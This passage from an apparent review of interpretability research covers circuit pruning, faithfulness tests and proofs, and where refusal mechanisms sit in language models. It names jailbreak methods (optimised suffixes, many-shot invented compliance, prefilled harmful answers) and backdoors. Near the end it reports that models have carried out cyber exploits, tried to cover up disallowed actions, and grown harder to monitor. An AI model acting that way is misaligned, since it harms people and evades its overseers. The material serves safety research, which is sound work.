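| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
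| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons. A full account of what a larger model does on one token therefore involves more neurons, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

### Whether neurons are already readable

Goodfire's researchers also question how much superposition there is to untangle. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. One circuit in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and so the model was not storing a car feature there.

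He also trained improved versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable. When he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

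Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, and another 7% have two related ones. He explains many of the apparently unrelated jobs as offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Weak activations often seem to reflect looser associations of the same kind. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

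Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about the author of the fourth Gospel and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" for both. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be readable even if no single neuron contributes much to it.

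A model can have both readable neurons and interference weights. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Connections between readable neurons would then still interfere, because they pass through the stream. The weight from "IN" to "utions" fits this account, since it connects an input token to an output token without passing through a neuron.

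A readable neuron can also have a rare second function. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode, meaning one kind of function, or one mode that matters far more than the rest. But they also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would usually be right for this neuron but would leave out the tornado mode.

Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions were less precise for weaker activations, which the 92.2% cut removes.

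All of these results depend on the text that researchers test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and glitch tokens (strings that make a model behave strangely). A 2.9% rise in average loss can't show whether weak activations contribute to refusal. Researchers could test this by repeating Goodfire's cut on jailbreaks and checking whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

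## Where safety mechanisms have been found

Whether a pruned graph preserves a safety mechanism depends on how many parts the mechanism has, how strong its connections are, and whether the graph can show them at all. A mechanism of twenty weak edges is small, but a pruning threshold would delete it. A single feature that redirects attention can be strong, but a default attribution graph won't show how it works at any threshold. Evidence that a safety-relevant behaviour depends on few parts is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't mean that a pruned graph would contain them.

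### A few weights behind harmful answers

The clearest evidence of concentration concerns how models write harmful answers once an attacker has got past their refusals. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the individual weights that models need for this. They disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For every weight W they then computed

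score(W) = average of W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes L by roughly minus its score, so a strongly negative score marks a weight that helps to produce the answer.

Many of these weights also help with ordinary writing. To avoid removing those, the team scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions, this time using absolute values, and left the weights near the top of this second ranking unchanged. They zeroed the remaining weights that had scored high for harmful answers.

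This removed about 0.0005–0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with requests from other datasets. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 1 (full and specific compliance).

| Attack | Model | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
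| Optimised nonsense suffix | Llama 8B | 0.281 | 0.002 |
| Translated request with role-play instructions | Qwen 32B | 0.337 | 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | Qwen 14B | 0.286 | 0.021 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | Llama 8B | 0.425 | 0.239 |
| Refusal disabled and the start of a harmful answer supplied | Llama 8B | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The last attack leaves much of the harmful ability in place, with the pruned Qwen models scoring 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). With 16 invented examples instead of 256, the pruned Llama model did no better than the original. The weights are therefore important but are not the whole mechanism. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a model with only these weights collapses.

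Pruning mostly preserved general abilities. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, and instruction following declined the most. Pruning did more damage on topics close to those that models learn to refuse. The pruned Llama model refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%.

Two controls make the result more convincing. Removing the same number of random weights, matched for size and location, had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability. Removing the weights for trivia answers damaged harmful answers about equally, so the method failed to isolate factual knowledge and does not simply cut out whatever ability a researcher chooses.

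The weights also serve several kinds of harm. Pruning those found with malware requests alone substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

Safety training seems to produce much of this concentration. Orgad and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, with refusal disabled and the start of an answer supplied. They let pruning lower trivia accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Pruning within that limit reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the model trained on example answers, and by 94.1% in the model trained further to prefer better answers over worse ones. They didn't run a controlled training experiment, so they can't tell which part of the further training was responsible. Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, which has no safety training, so its circuits may be a poor guide to how concentrated safety mechanisms are in current models.

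*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar result with a gradient-free method. Removing parameters linked to unsafe behaviour substantially reduced unsafe outputs and made models more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of general ability. But a fall in unsafe outputs can reflect more refusals. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmfulness by 65.5% with a loss of at most 5 points of trivia accuracy, but by only 12.2% once they had disabled refusal.

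### Producing harm and recognising it

Pruned models that had lost much of their ability to write harmful answers could still recognise harmful requests. The pruned Llama model labelled essentially all of them harmful, and its explanations of the harm scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning. Orgad and colleagues had to supply the first words of each answer, because the pruned models otherwise refused most requests to explain the harm.

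Recognition got worse in some respects. Llama labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, and the quality of the 14B Qwen model's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9.

Conversely, pruning the weights behind refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. The sets of weights for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm barely overlap, with no two sets sharing more than 3.3% of their combined weights. A graph could therefore show how a model recognises a dangerous request without showing anything about how it would write the answer.

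Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, so most of the underlying knowledge must have remained. Some of the restored answers looked like harmful answers but had little usable content.

A mechanism that involves few weights can still be spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning had the same effect as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11–16% of each model. For harmful answers, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and in the Qwen models even half the layers were not enough. Refusal occupied fewer layers even though it involved more weights in this test, which used an older method for refusal that removes about 2,600 times as many weights as the team's own.

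This makes the 0.0005% figure hard to translate into a share of a graph's edges. Llama's 32 layers contain 224 large weight matrices. If the harmful-answer weights were spread evenly, each matrix would contain about 180 to 360 of them. In a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, nearly every node could then contain a small part of the mechanism.

Emergent misalignment is a failure in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. It depends on another set of weights. An earlier version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* attributed it to the concentration of the weights for harmful answers. The current version does not support that explanation, because pruning those weights before fine-tuning only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment.

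Pruning did work when it targeted the misalignment itself. For each of three subjects (medical advice, extreme sports and financial advice), the team fine-tuned a model on 5,000 bad examples and collected its answers to 1,000 other prompts. They used those answers to score the original model's weights, pruned that model, and then fine-tuned the pruned version on the bad examples. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the chosen subject but showed less misalignment elsewhere. In most cases, pruning the weights found with one subject also helped with another. So a circuit for answering harmful requests would be the wrong place to look for this failure.

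### One feature behind withheld answers

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which a single feature controls much of a safety behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The model often gave the wrong option instead of openly refusing.

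A "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which normally activates when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, was largely responsible. Pushing it in the negative direction restored accuracy to 93%.

Harm detection seems to involve more parts. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. Strengthening it on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene in more and earlier layers. The model may combine evidence of harm across many layers before it activates the refusal feature. If so, a pruned graph could keep the refusal feature and lose much of what triggers it. These results are preliminary and cover one narrow task, as Anthropic notes.

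### Would a general score keep these parts?

Both studies found their mechanisms by looking for a particular behaviour. A score based on ordinary text might rank the same parts much lower.

A general pruning rule might keep the harmful-answer weights in a graph with 1% of the weights but lose them in a much sparser one. Orgad and colleagues spared the weights that mattered most for harmless instructions, so the ones they removed can't be at the very top of a general ranking. Their size doesn't distinguish them either, because removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. But removing the harmful-answer weights raised Llama's perplexity on ordinary text from 6.8 to 7.1, an increase in loss of ln(7.1/6.8) ≈ 0.04 nats per token. That is a lot for so few weights, which suggests that many of them would rank well above average.

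A graph averaged over ordinary text would probably preserve the refuse-and-redirect feature less well, because the feature mainly activates on harmful requests, which are rare in such text. A graph of one refused request avoids that problem, but only if the feature acts through a connection that the graph includes.

A score designed for a specific behaviour solves the ranking problem, but only if researchers know which behaviour to look for. Orgad and colleagues had hundreds of examples of harmful answers, but researchers won't have such examples for a behaviour they don't yet suspect.

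### Refusals that a graph cannot trace

Some mechanisms are missing from an attribution graph before pruning begins. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write an office macro that searches for passwords, even though the request had scrambled spelling and random capitals. In the graph of this refusal, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. These have no readable meaning and no inputs, so nobody can trace what activated the refusal features where the reply begins.

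The edges from those error nodes may be strong, so a looser threshold would not help. The transcoder, which supplies the graph's features, reproduces the model poorly on text unlike its training data. Attackers often disguise requests as this kind of text, so the graphs may be least readable on the prompts that matter most for safety.

Other features matter because they are inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, part of the explanation is why these features stayed off, but a default graph has no nodes for them.

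Researchers can add nodes for inactive features, but first they need to know which of tens of millions to add. Lindsey and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active for either name. Researchers could also ablate the active features one at a time and record which inactive ones switch on.

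The same gap affects graphs of successful jailbreaks. If a model complies because its refusal features never activated, those features are missing from the graph. Comparing the jailbreak with a plain version of the same request that the model refuses should reveal some of them. This is harder when no version of the request produces a refusal.

A graph that covers all prompts at once would have nodes for these features but could still lose the connections between them. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together. A filter that removes interference by keeping only connections between features that are often active together would therefore delete the connection between these two.

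### Explaining where the model attends

Default attribution graphs also treat each attention pattern as fixed, so they show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to one token instead of another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the default graph shows that it answers "B" because it attended to the "B" in the question. The graph omits the more interesting step, which is how the model selected the option to attend to.

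Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. Since both come from the residual stream, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

contribution of features i and j = aᵢ aⱼ (fᵢᵀ W f′ⱼ)

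Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the current position, aⱼ and f′ⱼ are those of a feature at the earlier token, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The rest of the score comes from bias terms and reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so a reader can see which heads to examine.

In the question about the war, the relevant heads attended more to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when other features indicated that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. Steering the "correct answer" features supported this account.

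The same approach shows how the refuse-and-redirect feature makes the model withhold answers. When the user states a harmful purpose, the model usually still represents the right option as correct. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. But the heads that normally select the right option no longer reliably attend to it. The refuse-and-redirect feature at the current position interacts negatively with harm-detection features on the earlier text, which lowers the attention score for that text. In one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

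A small change in score can reverse the choice. If a head scores the right option 3 and the wrong one 2, the softmax function, which turns scores into shares of attention, gives them 73% and 27%. If the harm-related interaction lowers the first score by 1.5, the shares become 38% and 62%. A default graph would treat these new shares as fixed and include no edge for the interaction that produced them.

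The repair has drawbacks. The number of possible paths through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues build their graphs from sparse autoencoders in every layer of the residual stream. This makes effects through the MLP blocks nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for prompts very similar to the one studied.

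Attention also depends on competition between tokens, which a list of contributions to one token's score does not fully explain. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions but cannot automatically pick out the important ones. The withheld answers depend on a negative contribution, so researchers could easily overlook a similar mechanism if they did not already suspect it.

Reconstruction errors also remain a problem. Anthropic found that they interact with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways its researchers have not fully explained.

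### How much lies below the threshold

It is hard to find direct measurements of how much of a refusal, deception or backdoor mechanism falls below a pruning threshold. (A backdoor is a hidden response to a secret trigger.) A control experiment by Orgad and colleagues comes close. They kept the highest-scoring weights for harmful answers and removed a similar number from just below them. Harmfulness still fell, but by less than when they removed the top group. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the two Qwen models, and it grew under stronger attacks. So the mechanism extends below the cut-off but is weaker there, at least in the larger models.

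*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. The researchers used it to look for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and their study shows what can happen when the parts outside a circuit are removed. They searched once with EAP-IG, which compared 265 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and once with IBCircuit, which learned which neurons to keep from 334 requests without harmless counterparts.

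The EAP-IG circuit kept 256 of the model's 364 nodes. Seth and colleagues measured how strongly it favoured refusing harmful requests, on a scale where 1 is the full model's behaviour on harmful requests and 0 is its behaviour on harmless ones:

| Signal outside the circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| Replaced with activations from a harmless request | 0.85 |
| Set to zero | −2.61 |

The circuit reproduces most of the refusal with resampled activations, but with activations set to zero it favours compliance with harmful requests more strongly than the full model does with harmless ones. Many evaluations limit scores to between 0 and 1, so they would report the second result as 0. A reader would conclude that the circuit had lost its tendency to refuse, when the tendency had reversed.

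The 108 discarded nodes ranked lowest, but together they clearly mattered. The reversal does not show, however, that they contain a hidden refusal mechanism. Setting them to zero also removes signals that are the same for harmful and harmless requests, and the remaining nodes may need those signals to work properly. The result comes from one small model and one random seed.

The IBCircuit neurons gave the correct response an average probability of 0.90, slightly better than the full model's 0.87. Seth and colleagues did not check whether the two searches found the same components, so the success of both is not yet evidence of a shared mechanism.

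A high faithfulness score is also a poor guide to which parts a developer can safely delete. Seth and colleagues pruned 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using ten different scoring methods and tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The results for five of the methods were:

| Scoring method | Share of original accuracy kept | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on loss) | 102.7% | 93.6 |
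| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | About 340,000 |

Researchers tested how faithful each circuit was by replacing the activations outside it with ones from another prompt. Across all ten methods, those with more faithful circuits on this test tended to keep less accuracy after pruning (Spearman correlation −0.78). The EAP-IG version answered about 43% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.5% for the unpruned model and 50% expected from guessing. But it had the lowest perplexity on ordinary text of any pruned version, so an engineer who checked only that measure would have chosen one of the worst models for the task.

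One likely reason for the negative correlation is that replacing activations with those from another prompt keeps the information the two prompts share, while pruning removes it. A quantization test gives this some support, because faithfulness under zero ablation significantly predicted how much accuracy remained (correlation 0.73), but faithfulness under replacement with another prompt's activations did not.

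The figure of −0.78 comes from a single model, task and random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that the correlation changes sign on other tasks. It was measured on reading questions, not refusal. It still shows that a faithful circuit can leave out parts the model needs, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. One can also build a model whose harmful behaviour depends on what a pruner removes.

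## Tests and proofs that a circuit matches its model

Researchers can use statistical tests or mathematical proofs to check whether a pruned circuit matches its model. Some of the statistical tests work on models with billions of parameters, but they rely on assumptions about how a model's parts combine. The proofs rely on fewer assumptions but so far cover only very small networks. Adversarial ablation and percentile bounds on the divergence, both described earlier, also check whether a circuit matches its model.

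### Testing what the search discarded

The weakest check looks for important parts that a search has set aside. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, developed one for attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate behind EAP. They apply this estimate to nodes instead of edges. Measuring every node directly is impractical in a large model because each node would need its own run. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion nodes if each neuron counts once per token position.

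Kramár and colleagues correct two faults in gradient-based estimates of each node's importance. Attention weights near 0 or 1 hardly respond to small changes, so a gradient can miss an important query or key. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. A node can also seem unimportant because its direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. To find these nodes, they repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time. They then measure the effects of the top-ranked nodes in the real model to remove false positives.

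To look for false negatives, they test random subsets of the remaining nodes:

1. Include each remaining node in the subset with probability p.
2. Replace the signals of the whole subset at once and record the change in the task metric.
3. Repeat many times with new subsets.
4. For each node, subtract the average change in runs without it from the average change in runs with it. The difference estimates the node's own effect.
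5. Find the smallest value θ for which a t-test can rule out, at the chosen confidence level, that any of these nodes has an effect larger than θ.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no node outside the top 1,024 changes the metric by more than θ". Each run provides information about all the remaining nodes, which reduces the compute needed. Kramár and colleagues used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a task with many prompt pairs, the test took much less compute than measuring 1,024 nodes on every pair.

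The test assumes that the effects of nodes add up, which is not true when nodes back each other up. Suppose removing either of two discarded nodes alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the metric by 1. The estimated effect of each node is then p, the chance that the other one is also in the subset. If p is 0.01, noise will probably hide the effect. The bound is still correct for each node separately, but it does not cover the pair.

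The test also averages over prompts. Kramár and colleagues found a few nodes that responded only to one particular name in the IOI task, and averaging over all names makes such nodes look unimportant.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A circuit's faithfulness score means little if most subgraphs of similar size would score equally well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random circuits made of paths from the input to the output. They used this sample to test whether a published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all such random circuits. To pass at the 5% significance level, the published circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

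The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring circuit and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges. Researchers had found all four circuits by hand.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model perform equally well on random examples of the task.
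- **Independence:** after the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added for comparison.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
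| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the edges in the IOI circuit without reducing faithfulness. The independence test is the most relevant to hidden mechanisms, because a failure means that information about the task remains outside the circuit.

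A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data do not reveal a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real problem. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 small.

### Explanations found in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests.

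The paper's remedy is to run the entire method on B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough for significance at the 5% level.

The paper tests this on probes, not circuits. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

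For circuits, every randomised copy would need its own search, which takes little compute with gradient-based methods but much more with learned masks. The test would still be worth running, because a circuit found by search will usually beat random circuits even if it doesn't reflect a real mechanism in the model. The nonsense pronoun task described earlier was an informal version of this test, and pruning still found a small circuit.

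If a circuit passes, its score reflects something the model learned in training. Another circuit might still score just as well.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Changing a few of the prompts used in a search can change the circuit it finds. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this that works with any search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p_del and search for a circuit using the rest.
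2. Repeat this 1,000 times and record the share of runs that include each component.
3. Certify a component as in the circuit if its share is above a threshold τ, and as out if its share is below 1 − τ. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out.

According to their theorem, each certified decision holds, with 99.9% confidence, for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

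r = ⌊ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p_del ⌋

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r examples. With probability p_del^r, a run deletes all of them, and the changes then make no difference. The share of runs that include a component can therefore move by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ ½

and solving for r gives the formula. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, r is 1. With p_del = 0.99, it is 59.

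Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged, but they prove only that the majority for each component is unchanged. In the first of these settings, a single change could lower a component's share from 0.95 to 0.55. That is still a majority but too low for certification, so repeating the procedure on the edited dataset could drop the component from the circuit.

On an image classifier, 1,000 runs of the method took only 2.4 times as long as a single search, because Anani and colleagues stored each image's scores and reused them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the largest language model they tested, the certified circuit answered every prompt correctly with 12.9% of the edges, while EAP-IG needed 30%.

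The theorem covers which components belong to the circuit, not whether the circuit behaves like the model. In one of Anani and colleagues' tests, on photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full model identified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits scored 94%. They take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better, but it also makes the circuits poor descriptions of the model, which gets nearly all these images wrong. The 94% also overstates the circuits' accuracy, because each circuit sees only images of its own class, and a circuit that always named that class would score 100%.

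Certification can exclude rare mechanisms from the circuit. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts for each language task, so a deletion rate of 99% leaves an average of one prompt per run. If a component matters on only 5% of prompts, roughly 5% of runs will include it, and with τ = 0.9 the procedure certifies that it is not part of the circuit. Like the edges that survive every pruning threshold, the components certified as part of the circuit are a stable core and may omit mechanisms that the model seldom uses.

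### Proofs over a whole region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do prove that a circuit's output stays close to its model's. Let f_G be the model and f_C the circuit, with every component outside it fixed at a constant value. Let Z be a set of small regions around chosen inputs. The circuit is input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

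This condition covers infinitely many inputs, so sampling alone cannot establish it. Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and two sets of outputs. The neural network verifier α,β-CROWN then calculates how far apart the outputs could be anywhere in the region. The search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can still prove the condition.

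They tested the method on four small vision networks, with regions around three images at a time for the three networks that classify images:

| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
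| Classifying small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The ordinary circuits came from the same search, but it checked sample inputs instead of requiring a proof and took less than a second. Most of these circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 components on the digits compared with 12.6 for the ordinary ones.

A second guarantee, patching robustness, concerns the choice of ablation. It keeps the inputs fixed and requires the circuit to stay within δ of the model when the components outside the circuit take any values the model could produce on inputs in the region. Proving this took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the condition.

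Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four degrees of minimality, which they illustrate with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six components with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = 0. The network's output is always x₂, and so is the output of each of these circuits:

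| Circuit | Degree of minimality | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of components breaks the circuit |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works |

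The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, yet both match the network on every possible input. So even a proof that a circuit matches the network perfectly does not identify a single mechanism.

A search that tries each component once always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds for circuits that satisfy both robustness guarantees, as long as the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of the signals the network produces on two inputs could also come from a single input. The last assumption is strong for a real network.

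These methods are far from ready for language models. The 72 checks on the photograph network took an average of about 41 seconds each. At that speed, checking each of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges once would take about 15 days, and checks on a transformer would be much harder. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verification programs improve.

Better verification would still leave open how to define the region of inputs a proof should cover. Slightly altering a photograph produces another photograph, but prompts consist of separate tokens, so a small region around one prompt's embeddings may contain no other prompt. A useful guarantee about refusal would have to cover rephrased, translated and disguised requests, which may lie far from the original.

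### Proofs about the full model

A different approach uses an explanation of a model to prove something about the full model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers that output the largest of K numbers. The bounds hold over all possible inputs.

Running the model on every input can prove such a bound, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with K. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million inputs for K = 4 and more than a billion billion for K = 10. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. If the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof only has to show that both steps work by a sufficient margin.

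The result concerns the full model, so the proof has to bound the effect of the parts the explanation leaves out rather than delete them. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs usually gave weaker bounds, but more faithful explanations gave stronger ones.

The main obstacle was a large number of small terms with no apparent structure. Working out how they combine on each input would make the proof long again, so a short proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. As with the 1,000 dropped edges in the earlier example, terms that would nearly cancel if their signs were random can then add up to a large shift. The proof therefore can't rule out errors on some inputs that the model gets right. Approximation errors in one step also carry into the next, which weakens the bound further.

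### Testing a graph on the full model

Researchers who use attribution graphs can reasonably answer these concerns by saying that they treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the full model, as Ameisen and colleagues do. Every component is present during the intervention, so the result does not depend on what pruning removed. For example, steering the "refuse-and-redirect" feature, as described earlier, provides good evidence that the feature helps to make Claude 3.5 Haiku withhold answers, however incomplete the graph was.

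Evidence from interventions can still mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which an intervention produced its effect by activating an alternative pathway. Researchers can reduce this risk by using activations of normal strength and checking that the feature is active when the behaviour occurs naturally.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An intervention can support the claim that a mechanism is present, but it cannot show that no other mechanism exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains why with an OR gate like the one described earlier, whose inputs A and B each copy a value X that is 0 or 1. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B are both perfectly faithful and equally small, so a preference for smaller circuits cannot decide between them.

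Interventions can distinguish the two circuits here. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention. But a researcher who has found only B has no particular reason to intervene on A. In a larger model, a second pathway may also be active only in some contexts, and according to the paper, finding the interventions that would reveal it is an open problem.

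Kramár and colleagues describe the same imbalance in their search for important nodes. Measuring the top-ranked nodes exposes the false positives, but finding every false negative would require measuring every node. Even that would test nodes only one at a time, and a component may have two backup routes. GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs, any of which could be those two routes.

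Many safety questions are about whether a mechanism is absent. A graph followed by an intervention can support a claim that a mechanism is present, such as "these features help the model refuse harmful requests". But a claim of absence, such as "the model has no hidden response to a secret trigger", covers every component, every combination of components and every input. The tests and proofs above support only narrower claims, such as "no single discarded node has a large average effect on these prompts" or "the circuit and the model agree near these images".

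### How the laboratories' aims have changed

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to decompose models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, choosing those where it has a comparative advantage.

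Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at other levels of abstraction.

One reason is that models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey expects interpretability to help find out why they did so.

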